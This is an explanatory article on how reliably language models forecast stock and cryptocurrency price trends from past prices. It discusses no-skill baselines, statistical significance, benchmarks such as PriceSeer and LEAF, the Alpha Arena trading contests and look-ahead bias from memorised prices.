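# How reliable are language models at forecasting price trends from past prices?

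## What is a model asked to do, and what would count as better than chance?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have set up to answer questions, and many people now ask them about money. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of people who use such tools, in which two-thirds said that ChatGPT had helped them make investment decisions.

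Users often give a chatbot a table of past prices, or a screenshot of a chart, and ask whether the price will go up. The reply is a trend forecast, a statement that a price will rise or fall over a stated period, with or without a probability. Traders were making such forecasts from past prices long before chatbots existed, a practice called technical analysis. To judge whether a chatbot's forecasts are any good, we need to know what a person with no insight would have scored, which is often not 50%.

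### Prices as numbers and as pictures

Price histories usually give an asset's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices (OHLC) for each period, often with the trading volume. The figures below are invented.

| Day (invented data) | Open | High | Low | Close | Volume (thousand shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100.00 | 102.10 | 99.40 | 101.50 | 820 |
| Tuesday | 101.60 | 103.00 | 101.20 | 102.70 | 910 |
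| Wednesday | 102.50 | 102.90 | 100.80 | 101.10 | 1,040 |
| Thursday | 101.00 | 103.60 | 100.70 | 103.20 | 1,180 |
| Friday | 103.40 | 105.00 | 103.10 | 104.60 | 1,350 |

A candlestick chart (in China, usually a "k-line" chart) draws each row as one candle. Wednesday's candle has a thick body from the open at 102.50 down to the close at 101.10, with one thin line up to the high of 102.90 and another down to the low of 100.80. Western charts mostly use green for a rise and red for a fall, and Chinese charts do the opposite, so a reader who assumes the wrong convention will mistake rises for falls. The five daily rows can also be combined into one weekly candle, which opens at 100.00, closes at 104.60 and ranges from 99.40 to 105.00.

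Wednesday's data, sent as text, becomes a line such as "102.50,102.90,100.80,101.10,1040". Software then splits the line into tokens, the short strings of characters that a language model operates on, and the way it splits them can affect the accuracy of the forecasts. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which spaces between the digits improved the forecasts of GPT-3 but worsened those of LLaMA-2, which already splits numbers into digits. *PriceSeer* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplied 249 days of such data for each of 110 US stocks. Chen and colleagues mostly supplied returns, the percentage changes from one period to the next. The closing prices in the table give returns of +1.2%, −1.6%, +2.1% and +1.4%.

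A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can receive the chart itself. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?*, drew a daily and a weekly chart for each stock, with at most 50 candles on each, a panel of volume bars, and three moving averages (lines that plot the mean closing price of the last 5, 20 or 90 periods). A chart conveys the same data less exactly than numbers do, since the model has to judge heights against an axis. Hu and colleagues also printed the stock's symbol and the date at the top. A model that recognises the stock and the date may have learned in training what happened next, which could introduce look-ahead bias, the error of testing a forecaster with information from after the forecast date. Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, removed names, dates and absolute prices, and rescaled each chart so that its first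 close was 100.

### Kinds of answer

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, twelve monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. They asked it to predict the index's direction over the next six months, coded as 1, 0 or −1, and to give a confidence between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues asked for closing prices three, five and ten trading days ahead. Hu and colleagues asked for the return over the next 30 trading days, as a number between −0.5 (a 50% loss) and 1.0 (a doubling), with zero for an unclear trend. Wang asked for the probability of a rise and let the model abstain.

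Researchers can convert most of these answers into a direction. For example, if a model forecasts a price of 105.20 from the table above, the answer counts as "up" because the last close was 104.60. Rankings are harder to convert. In another of their tests, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to order them by the coming week's return. All ten stocks could fall, including the one ranked first, so a good ranking isn't evidence that a model can tell whether a price will rise or fall, which is what most users ask.

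The same researchers also asked GPT-4o for a range for next month's return. The model had to give a low value that the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Together, these values form an 80% prediction interval.

### Why the task is hard

If everyone could see from a chart that a share now at $100 would trade at $105 tomorrow, buyers would bid it up towards $105 today, leaving little of the rise for tomorrow. Economists call a price with no such predictable rise or fall a martingale. Its expected next value is its present value, whatever path it took to get there. In symbols, E[P(t+1) | P(t), P(t−1), …] = P(t). A random walk is stricter, because each price change must also be independent of every earlier change. Real markets uncontroversially violate this independence, because large moves cluster. A turbulent week makes another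 turbulent week more likely, without indicating which way the price will go.

Share prices also drift upwards over the years, since investors want some reward for their risk. *Fads, Martingales, and Market Efficiency* (Lehmann, 1988) explains that this drift is nearly negligible over a day or a week because, in an efficient market, a company's underlying value hardly changes in any predictable way over so short a time. For example, a share with an expected return of 8% a year and an annual standard deviation of 30% has an expected daily gain of 0.03% and a daily standard deviation of 1.9%, assuming 252 trading days a year. If its returns follow a bell curve, the share would be expected to rise on 50.7% of days and in 60.5% of years.

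Prices do depart from the martingale, though. The best-documented departure is short-term reversal, in which a stock's return in one month tends to be followed by a move in the opposite direction the next. Jegadeesh (1990), in *Evidence of Predictable Behavior of Security Returns*, found this pattern and also found that returns twelve months apart tended to have the same sign. When Jegadeesh sorted stocks by forecasts built from these correlations, the top tenth beat the bottom tenth by 2.49% a month between 1934 and 1987.

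Lehmann (1990), in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, found that weekly returns tended to reverse among stocks on the New York and American exchanges between 1962 and 1986. One week's winners lost 0.35% to 0.55% on average the next week, and its losers gained 0.86% to 1.24%. A portfolio that bought the losers and bet against the winners made money in about 90% of weeks, but it required roughly three dollars of trading a week for every dollar invested in the losers. A cost of 0.4% per trade, about what discount brokers then charged individuals, eliminated the profit.

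The effect has since shrunk. According to *Short term reversals and the efficiency of liquidity provision*, Jegadeesh's strategy has earned no significant return since 2000 except among the very smallest companies. In *Reversals and the returns to liquidity provision*, Dai, Medhat and colleagues (2023) put the plain monthly reversal at 0.31% a month between 1973 and 2021, with a t-statistic of 1.68, which is weak evidence of any effect. When they removed price moves linked to earnings announcements and to whole industries, the reversal rose to 1.08% a month and the statistical evidence for it became very strong. They argue that traders who buy during a rush of selling pay a depressed price and earn the rebound as compensation, whereas a fall caused by real news gives no reason to expect a rebound.

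Medhat and Schmeling (2022), in *Short-term Momentum*, found reversal only among stocks with low turnover, the fraction of a company's shares that changes hands. High-turnover stocks tended to continue in the same direction. The right inference from a good month may therefore depend on how many shares the company has issued, which OHLC data do not include.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether charts contain anything more than this. A survey of the literature, *What Do We Know About the Profitability of Technical Analysis?* (Park and Irwin, 2007), found that early studies reported profits in currency and futures markets but not in stocks, while later ones reported profits in a range of markets, at least until the early 1990s. Many of the positive results may reflect data snooping, because when enough rules are tested on the same history, some will look profitable by luck. *Seven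 Pitfalls of Technical Analysis* calls the practice "voodoo finance". But some patterns have held up on new data. Jegadeesh and Titman first documented momentum, the tendency of stocks that did well over the past several months to keep doing well, using earlier data. Their *Profitability of Momentum Strategies* (1999) showed that it remained profitable in the 1990s.

The strongest recent evidence that price charts can help forecast returns comes from machine learning. Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2023), in *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, trained an image-recognition network on price charts and found patterns that forecast returns and differ from the ones traders usually look for. Murray, Xia and Xiao (2024), in *Charting by machines*, used past returns alone to forecast which stocks would do better than others, and the forecasts worked well even among the 500 largest companies. Past prices therefore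 have some predictive value, but the edge is small. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, puts the accuracy of Jiang, Kelly and Xiu's network at 52% to 53% on the direction of one-month returns, even though the network was trained specifically for this purpose. A chatbot has had no such training, so a claim that it gets 60% or 70% right from a pasted chart deserves suspicion.

### What a guess would score

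The hit rate is the share of forecasts that get the direction right. A forecaster should beat the hit rate of a no-skill baseline, a rule that needs no insight, such as always answering "up". If 56% of the stocks in a test rose, that rule would score 56%, which is higher than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Whether a model beats chance can depend on the baseline, as results from Hu and colleagues show. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 51.3% on S&P 500 stocks. That is above the 50% expected from coin flips but below the 53.5% that "always up" would have scored, since 4,500 of the 8,408 outcomes were rises. On the HS300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51.5%, while "always down" would have scored 52.0%.

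Because nobody knew in advance that most of the Chinese outcomes would be falls, a fairer comparison is with random guesses that forecast a fall as often as the model did. Claude Haiku 4.5 forecast a fall 73.4% of the time. Random guesses at that rate would be expected to correctly forecast 73.4% of the falls and 26.6% of the rises, for an overall hit rate of 50.9%. The model correctly forecast 73.9% of the falls and 27.2% of the rises. Nearly all of its apparent success on falling stocks came from how often it forecast a fall, leaving about half a percentage point that could be due to skill or luck.

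Liang and colleagues report average hit rates of 60%, 53% and 51% at three, five and ten days, and believe these show a potential for "substantial profits". They do not report how often a forecast of "always up" would have been right on the same days, so the hit rates are hard to interpret.

Price forecasts have their own baseline, "no change", which repeats the last price. Zhang and Zhang point out that using today's close to forecast tomorrow's will usually give a very small error and be worthless to a trader. In the invented table, Thursday's close differs from Friday's by only 1.3%. An average error of 2% or 3% a few days ahead therefore shows skill only if it is smaller than the error from repeating the last price.

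A test also has to rule out luck. The standard error of a hit rate measures how far it typically differs from the true rate by chance. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of independent forecasts. Suppose a chatbot gets 56 out of 100 forecasts right in a test where rises and falls were equally common. If it were only guessing, p would be 0.5 and the standard error would be five percentage points, so 56% is only 1.2 standard errors above 50%. About one in seven people tossing coins would do as well or better. A test needs 2,500 forecasts for a hit rate of 52% to be two standard errors above 50%.

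The forecasts also have to be independent, but forecasts for many stocks on the same day are not, because stocks rise and fall together. Claude Haiku 4.5's score comes from 4,775 forecasts, covering about 300 stocks on roughly sixteen dates. The formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points. If hits on the same date had a correlation of just 0.05 (an assumed figure, and probably a low one), the sample would be equivalent to about 300 independent forecasts, and the standard error would be 2.9 points. None of the gaps in the last few paragraphs would then be strong evidence in either direction.

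### Scoring probabilities and intervals

Calibration is the natural test of a forecast such as "70% likely to rise," because a hit rate can't check the stated probability. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. The equivalent for prediction intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. An 80% interval should contain about 80% of outcomes, and lower coverage usually means that the intervals are too narrow.

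Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 56% of stocks rise, a forecaster who says "56%" about every one of them is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones will rise. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell rises from falls. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall), so lower is better.

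Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of a rise on ten occasions and the price rises on six of them. Each rise contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each fall (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the model's Brier score, where lower is better, is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64)/10 = 0.28. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the model's probabilities were worse than even odds although its hit rate was 60%. Had it said 60% every time, it would have scored 0.24.

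Wang uses this property to measure unfounded confidence. In one test, the computer scores each chart twice, once as if the price had risen and once as if it had fallen, so the chart can't help. For a stated probability p, the average score is ½(p − 1)² + ½p², which simplifies to ¼ + (p − ½)². The best answer is therefore 50%, and any other answer adds a penalty equal to the square of its distance from 50%. An answer of 80% adds a penalty of 0.09, however persuasively the model explains the chart.

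### Price history and news

The studies people often cite to defend chatbot price forecasts mostly show language models predicting returns from news. Chen and colleagues list several in which GPT models forecast daily returns from headlines with some success, and they treat that as separate from their own question of what a model does with past returns and charts. Zhang and Zhang also list reading news and processing price series as different uses of a language model.

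There are good reasons to expect different results from headlines and from past prices. A headline may contain information that the market has not fully absorbed, and language models are best at interpreting text. Every other trader can already see past prices, and the model has to process them as a sequence of digits or as a picture. In ordinary use, a chatbot may draw on both, because one with web search may look up news about a company whose chart the user has pasted in. If its answer then proves right, the user can't tell whether the chart contributed to it.

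## Do forecasts beat chance on prices the model has never seen?

Testing a model only on outcomes after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, rules out look-ahead bias because the model cannot have memorised prices that did not yet exist. But this evidence builds up slowly. Most such tests cover weeks or months, whereas a test on old prices can cover decades.

### PriceSeer: 110 stocks from one start date

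For PriceSeer, Liang and colleagues downloaded about a year of daily prices and volumes, up to 7 November 2025, for 110 US stocks in 11 sectors. Six models, all released before that date, predicted each stock's closing price three, five and ten trading days ahead. The researchers prompted each model to act as a financial data analyst, naming the stock and the date to forecast. The table shows the results when the models received only the price history. "Price error" is the average gap between the predicted and actual price, as a percentage of the actual price.

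| Model | Hit rate, 3 days | Hit rate, 5 days | Hit rate, 10 days | Price error, 3 days | Price error, 5 days | Price error, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 52% | 46% | 2.17% | 2.82% | 5.04% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 51% | 46% | 2.14% | 2.68% | 5.10% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 57% | 57% | 2.27% | 2.53% | 4.30% |
| o3 | 58% | 54% | 50% | 2.28% | 2.82% | 4.60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 53% | 59% | 2.66% | 3.10% | 5.18% |
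| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 51% | 49% | 2.58% | 2.85% | 4.70% |
| Average | 60% | 53% | 51% | 2.35% | 2.80% | 4.82% |

A lasting hit rate of 70% would be surprising, because the network that Jiang, Kelly and Xiu trained on price charts gets 52% to 53%. If the 110 outcomes were independent, the standard error would be √(0.25/110), or 4.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 70% would then be more than four standard errors above 50%, a gap that luck would almost never produce.

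But the forecasts all appear to start from the same day. The data end on 7 November, and in the accompanying investment test, Liang and colleagues buy on that day and sell three, five or ten trading days later. They mention no other start date. The three-day column therefore covers a single three-day period, during which most of the 110 stocks may have moved together.

If the correlation between each pair of outcomes is ρ, n outcomes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 110 stocks and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, that is 110/22.8, or about five. The standard error rises to 23 points, so 70% is less than one standard error above 50%. Averaging the six models doesn't solve this problem, because they all forecast the same 110 outcomes.

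A correlation of 0.2 is not an extreme assumption. If returns follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 between two stocks' returns produces a correlation of 0.2 between their directions. If a model forecasts a rise for nearly every stock, its hits will be about as correlated as the stocks' directions. The correlation matters less for a model that forecasts as many falls as rises, because a general rise in the market makes half its forecasts right and half wrong. Liang and colleagues do not report how often each model forecast a rise.

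There is a hint in the table that the market's direction explains much of the models' hit rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have nearly identical hit rates at every horizon. Their rates are the two highest at three days and tie for the lowest at ten. Two models that mostly forecast rises would produce this pattern if most of the stocks rose at first and then fell below their starting prices by the tenth day.

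The evidence for some skill is strongest for GPT-5. It was right more than half the time at all three horizons and had the lowest price errors at five and ten days, which makes it worth testing on other dates. But the three results are not independent, because the horizons overlap: the ten-day outcome includes the first three days. With six models tested, one could also easily look consistent by luck.

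The models' average price errors are about what a forecaster would get by repeating the last price. The error of that forecast equals the size of the stock's move, which Liang and colleagues do not report but which can be estimated. If a share's returns follow a bell curve with annual standard deviation σ, the average size of its move over h trading days is about 0.8 × σ × √(h/252). Repeating the last price would match the models' average errors at three, five and ten days if σ were 27%, 25% and 30% respectively, which are ordinary values for individual US shares.

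Liang and colleagues also found smaller errors in sectors such as consumer staples and utilities than in technology and healthcare, and concluded that the sectors with smaller errors are more predictable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's three-day error, for example, was 0.62% for consumer staples and 4.13% for healthcare. But this difference is not evidence of skill, because any forecast close to the last price will have a small error on a share that hardly moves.

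When forecasting technology stocks ten days ahead, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an error of 11.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 5.3%. Either DeepSeek forecast large moves that didn't happen, or Gemini correctly forecast real ones. Comparing both errors with that of a "no change" forecast would have shown which explanation was right.

### Newer models against simple rules

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) covers many more dates and tests newer models. Its test includes 1,410 one-day forecasts from April to September 2026, 47 for each of 30 of the largest US companies. The models had to predict whether the price would rise by more than 0.5%, fall by more than 0.5%, or do neither. Given only past prices, Claude Opus 5 was right 39.7% of the time, Grok 4.20 38.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 38.7%, while two small Gemma models scored about 33%.

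The larger models scored above the 33.3% expected from picking one of three answers at random, but the three answers are not equally likely. A share with an annual standard deviation of 30% and an expected return of 8% moves by less than 0.5% on only about a fifth of days and rises by more than that on about 40%, so always answering "up" would do about as well as Claude Opus 5. Over two days, by the same calculation, "always up" would score about 43%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 44.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 43.3%. The real shares of rises and falls in the sample may have differed from these estimates, but the scores can be explained without any skill.

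The most favourable result in the study comes from 40 mid-sized companies, where a rise or fall had to exceed 5% to count. From prices alone, Claude Opus 5 forecast the six-month direction correctly in 54.7% of cases, while Grok 4.20 was correct in 6.4% of cases on the same questions. A score so far below random guessing suggests that Grok kept giving an answer that was rarely right, and Claude may likewise have kept giving one that was usually right. The 234 forecasts amount to about six per company, and their six-month periods mostly overlap because they start a month apart. Claude may have read the trend well in 2026, but with so much overlap the result is close to a single success.

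Tan and colleagues also asked for exact prices, and repeating the last price beat every other method they tried on stocks and commodities. They attribute this to market efficiency. Their results on electricity demand support that explanation. Forecasting hourly demand three days ahead from past numbers alone, Claude Opus 5 had an average error of 0.484 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.491 for TimesFM 3.0 and 0.474 for Chronos-2, two models built for numerical series. A general language model can therefore be about as accurate as specialist software on a series with regular patterns. Its failure on share prices is probably due more to the prices being hard to predict than to a general weakness with numbers.

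*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could look up prices, technical indicators and news for S&P 500 stocks before forecasting returns over 1 to 126 trading days. GPT-5.6 got the direction right 78% of the time, Claude Fable 5 79% and GLM-5.3 82%. A simple momentum rule, which predicts that a trend will continue, was right 60% of the time.

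However, Guo and colleagues used the answers to select the questions behind these figures. They kept a question only if the evidence available on the day supported the price move that followed. A model that followed the evidence would therefore score well on these questions, even if such evidence did not predict prices in general.

For March to June 2026, Guo and colleagues also tested the models on all 412 candidate questions, of which only 130 had passed the selection. They scored each forecast from 0 to 100. A forecast in the wrong direction scored 0, and one in the right direction scored higher the closer it was to the actual move. If a stock rose 5%, a forecast of +3% scored 75 and one of +0.5% scored 18. The momentum rule averaged 28.3, higher than GPT-5.6 (26.6), Claude Fable 5 (25.3) and GLM-5.3 (19.3).

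Scores in the high twenties seem to be roughly what a forecaster with no skill would get. In another experiment, on the selected questions, Guo and colleagues shuffled the forecasts of a model they had trained among stocks with the same horizon, so most forecasts were attached to the wrong stock. The hit rate dropped to 51%, but the average score was still 28.3.

The scoring favours forecasts of large moves, so the momentum rule's small lead doesn't prove that it predicted direction better. GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 typically forecast moves about 40% as large as those that occurred. If returns are mostly unpredictable, a forecast of the expected return should be small, though Guo and colleagues call the models' small forecasts a weakness.

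The three models also predicted gains on about 70% of the selected questions, although only 51% of the stocks rose. Their scores fell by 15 to 45 points between the earliest test period, which began in May 2025, and the latest, while the momentum rule's score barely changed. All three models came out between June and August 2026, so they may have learned some of the earlier outcomes in training. Such look-ahead bias would produce this decline.

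GPT-5 did somewhat better in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), a live test of forecasting how markets move when governments release economic data. It scored 0.572 for direction, where 0.5 is a coin toss and larger events count for more. That was statistically indistinguishable from the score of auto-ARIMA, an old statistical method that automatically chooses a formula to predict the next value from recent ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below 0.5, and Qwen3-235B came last at 0.388. Both did well on another measure that also counted the size of the move, because their cautious forecasts avoided large errors.

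Forecasters in the finance industry report similar problems. *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, quotes Alexander Denev of the forecasting firm Turnleaf Analytics, who compared inflation forecasts from chatbots and other large models with those from his firm's much simpler models. He says the large models' errors were so big that the two "cannot be compared". Denev has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he sells the simpler models, but his explanation is plausible. He says a model trained on decades of data needs a lot of new data before its forecasts reflect a change in the economy, whereas a model with few parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) adjusts quickly. The asset manager BlackRock also tried forecasting with language models, then gave more attention to models that update continuously.

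However, Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, with no training for the task, could beat models built for particular forecasting tasks if the researchers formatted the numbers well. That result was for time series in general, many of which, like electricity demand, have daily or seasonal cycles that stock prices lack.

Zhang and Zhang also report results for a GPT model that researchers trained directly on daily stock returns. Each day, a trading strategy bought the tenth of stocks with the model's highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. It earned an average of 119% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 6.5. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns, and a ratio above 2 is rare.

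The strategy put equal amounts into each stock regardless of company size, and small stocks are expensive to trade in quantity. Zhang and Zhang caution that the result is subject to practical constraints. The result also concerns ranking stocks, and it comes from a specialised model rather than a chatbot.

### Alpha Arena: trading on numbers alone

Some companies and researchers have tested models by giving them money to trade. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Its first season, from 17 October to 3 November 2025, was close to a price-only test because the models received market numbers but no news. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* sets out the rules.

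Six models each had $10,000 of real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. They could bet that Bitcoin, Ethereum or any of four other cryptocurrencies would rise or fall, using perpetual futures, which allow positions much larger than the trader's deposit. Every two to three minutes, each model received recent prices and volumes, technical indicators calculated from them, some data on the futures market, and the state of its account. It then chose to buy, bet on a fall, hold or close a position. To open a position, it also had to give its confidence, a target price at which to take profits and a "stop" price at which to cut losses.

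In trials before the season, Nof1 found that several models misread prices listed from newest to oldest. They assumed the oldest price came first, even though the prompt explained the order, and so mistook rises for falls. Putting the oldest price first fixed the error, which could also affect anyone who pastes a price table into a chatbot.

News outlets report different final balances. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, while ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives balances that Nof1's founder posted.

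| Model (starting balance $10,000) | Final balance, from Benzinga | Final balance, from ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

In both accounts, two models made money, four lost heavily, and the six together lost between 28% and 30%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* also reports that GPT-5 lost 63%. GPT-5 showed the strongest evidence of skill in PriceSeer, which began only days after the contest ended. The markets were different, but GPT-5's contest results showed no sign of a general talent for reading price histories.

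One trade that Nof1 describes in detail shows how much these results depend on luck. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth about 6.5 times its account. It cited "strong momentum" and several indicators, and gave its confidence as 0.72. It set a target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361. Bitcoin reached the target less than 16 hours later, and the trade made about $1,840, or 18% of the account, on a price rise of under 3%.

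If bitcoin's price is a martingale, the trade's expected profit before fees is zero, so the chance p of hitting the target before the stop satisfies p × $2,974 = (1 − p) × $1,665, where the dollar amounts are the distances from the purchase price to the target and to the stop. This gives p = 36%, so a trader with no skill would win more than a third of trades like this one, and each win would look like a successful forecast. Claude's account was up 23% shortly before this trade closed, and two weeks later it was down 31% or 42%, depending on the source.

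The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) tested whether luck alone could explain the contest's results by simulating traders that bought and sold the same six cryptocurrencies at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. Around 27 October, when Qwen and DeepSeek had each more than doubled their money, about 10% of the random traders had done as well as the best model. By the end, none of the six models stood out from the random traders. The October peak is weaker evidence of skill than the 10% figure suggests, because if six independent traders each have a 10% chance of such a result, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them will get it.

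Fees also had a large effect on the results. In Nof1's trial runs, the models traded so often for such small gains that costs dominated their results, and Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades. Even so, according to Benzinga, Gemini made 238 trades during the season, compared with 38 for Claude.

### Later contests

Alpha Arena's next round, usually called Season 1.5, moved to US technology stocks. The student paper *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* dates it from 20 November to 3 December 2025. Eight models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each received $10,000 for each of four contests. According to ForkLog, one contest gave the models news and a memory of past decisions, one stressed protecting capital, one showed them their rivals' results, and one required heavy borrowing on every trade. Because this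 round added news, the results no longer measure what models can do with prices alone.

The models lost about a third of their money overall and made a profit in only 6 of the 32 results, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The best result came from Grok 4.20 in the contest where it could see its rivals' results. It placed 158 trades there, while Qwen, which had won the first season, placed 1,418 under the same prompt. Nof1 has since been preparing a second season in which models can search the web and take several steps before they trade. Nof1's business is selling a sophisticated system to put around language models, and its founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that the models "can't really make money by themselves" without one.

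Researchers have built their own contests. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), models manage a portfolio of US stocks with live data and separately bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of real events. AI-Trader, another live contest from 2025, also supplies news, according to Tan and colleagues.

Jiang, Li and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong had ten models trade currencies in live markets (*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*). After six weeks, Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the highest returns, GPT and GLM were close to break-even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had lost substantially more. Trading more often did not reliably bring higher returns. Qwen had also done well in Alpha Arena's first season, which is weak evidence in its favour, but DeepSeek had come second in that contest and had one of the larger losses in this one. Both comparisons are imperfect because model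 versions and markets changed between the contests.

The largest live record comes from a laboratory that runs trading agents for paying users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts funded with users' own money. For 21 days in February and March 2026, an agent based on Qwen3-235B in each account traded 12 "memecoins", cryptocurrencies that people buy largely as a joke or a gamble. A second group of agents traded perpetual futures from June to August, mostly with pretend money. Neither group showed any ability to forecast price direction, and the second lost money and did worse than a comparison group of ordinary retail traders.

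The laboratory had good reason to prefer a better result, which makes its report more credible. But the 3,505 accounts all used one model in one small market during the same three weeks, so their results are correlated, as in PriceSeer, and don't count as independent tests.

### What a few weeks of trading can show

The Sharpe ratio gives a rough idea of how long a contest would have to last to separate skill from luck. If a trader's true annual ratio is S, their average return after T years is expected to be about S × √T standard errors above that of a safe investment. Alpha Arena's first season lasted 17 days, or 0.047 years, so even an outstanding trader with a ratio of 2 would be expected to finish only 0.43 standard errors ahead, too little to distinguish from luck. After six weeks, the figure would be 0.68. That trader would need a full year to reach two standard errors, and a trader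 with a ratio of 1, still very good, would need four years.

The more models enter a trading contest, the more likely it is that at least one profits by luck, so the winner's profit is almost no evidence of forecasting skill. The blog Flat Circle counted 11 trading contests between AI models, according to ThinkAdvisor. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. If eight models each have a 40% chance of ending in profit by luck, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 98%.

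The same model can also get different results from the same market. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran trading agents through a rally, a long decline and a crash in the US stock market. These were past periods, but Wang checked every run for look-ahead. Two runs of one model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the model's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A gap of that size between single runs of two models is therefore no evidence that one model is better.

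The agents' returns came mainly from "beta", the gain or loss anyone would have made by holding similar kinds of stocks, rather than "alpha", the part that might reflect skill. A model that tends to buy will look skilled in a rising market. Nof1 found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever bet on a fall, and the newer models that Guo and colleagues tested also predicted gains too often. A contest that compares profits without adjusting for beta will rank models partly by how well their trading habits happened to suit the market.

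Losses, like profits, need careful interpretation, because a model can forecast slightly better than chance and still lose money. Suppose it gets 52% of its forecasts right and the price moves by 1% each time. Its average gain is 0.52% − 0.48%, or 0.04% per trade, so a cost of 0.1% per trade would leave it with an average loss of 0.06%. Alpha Arena's losses are therefore good evidence that these models traded poorly on their own, with heavy borrowing and frequent fees, but much weaker evidence about whether their forecasts were better than chance.

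Short contests are more informative about behaviour, because a model makes hundreds or thousands of decisions in a few weeks. Nof1 could see within days which models traded too often, took the largest positions or misread the order of the data. When Wang added one rule about how much cash to hold to a GPT-based agent's prompt, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, and the effect appeared in all six pairs of runs. An agent can evidently follow a trading rule reliably, whether or not the rule makes money.

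## Why do tests on past prices overstate a model's skill?

To test a model on past prices, a researcher might give it a share's history up to 1 March 2022 and ask for the price a month later. But most current models were trained on text written after that date, including price tables, market reports and articles explaining why the share rose or fell. A correct answer may therefore come from memory rather than forecasting skill, even if the prompt contains nothing from after 1 March and the model justifies its answer using only the prices it was given.

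Investment researchers have long guarded against a simpler kind of look-ahead bias in backtests, which are tests of a forecasting or trading rule on past data. In that kind, information from after the forecast date gets into the test data, and a careful programmer can remove it. A language model's knowledge of later events is stored in its parameters, so cleaning the test data can't remove it.

### What models recall

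In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's closing level on 8,488 trading days between January 1990 and September 2023. They also asked for the month-end prices of individual companies. The model's training data end in October 2023, so they repeated the questions for later dates.

| What GPT-4o had to supply | Average error before cutoff | Direction right before cutoff | Average error after cutoff | Direction right after cutoff |
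|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 level, from the date alone | 0.61% | 80.6% | 16.87% | 45.7% |
| S&P 500 level, with the two previous closes | 0.50% | 80.8% | 0.64% | 54.4% |
| Share price, largest fifth of companies, from the date alone (since 2014) | 3.16% | 79.5% | 27.32% | 46.4% |
| Share price, smallest fifth of companies, from the date alone (since 2014) | 15.24% | 48.6% | 97.83% | 29.7% |

The test in the second row is the closest to what a user does when pasting in recent prices. The price error barely changes at the cutoff, because repeating yesterday's price gets close to today's. The hit rate drops from 81% before the cutoff to 54% after it, and a rising market could explain the 54% without any skill. Testing GPT-4o only on the earlier period would therefore have greatly overstated its skill.

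Recall was strongest for large companies and recent years. Given only the date, GPT-4o got the direction of Meta's month-end price right 99% of the time, compared with 73% for Apple, whose prices in the test go back to 1990. Tests on a few famous stocks are therefore the most exposed to this bias.

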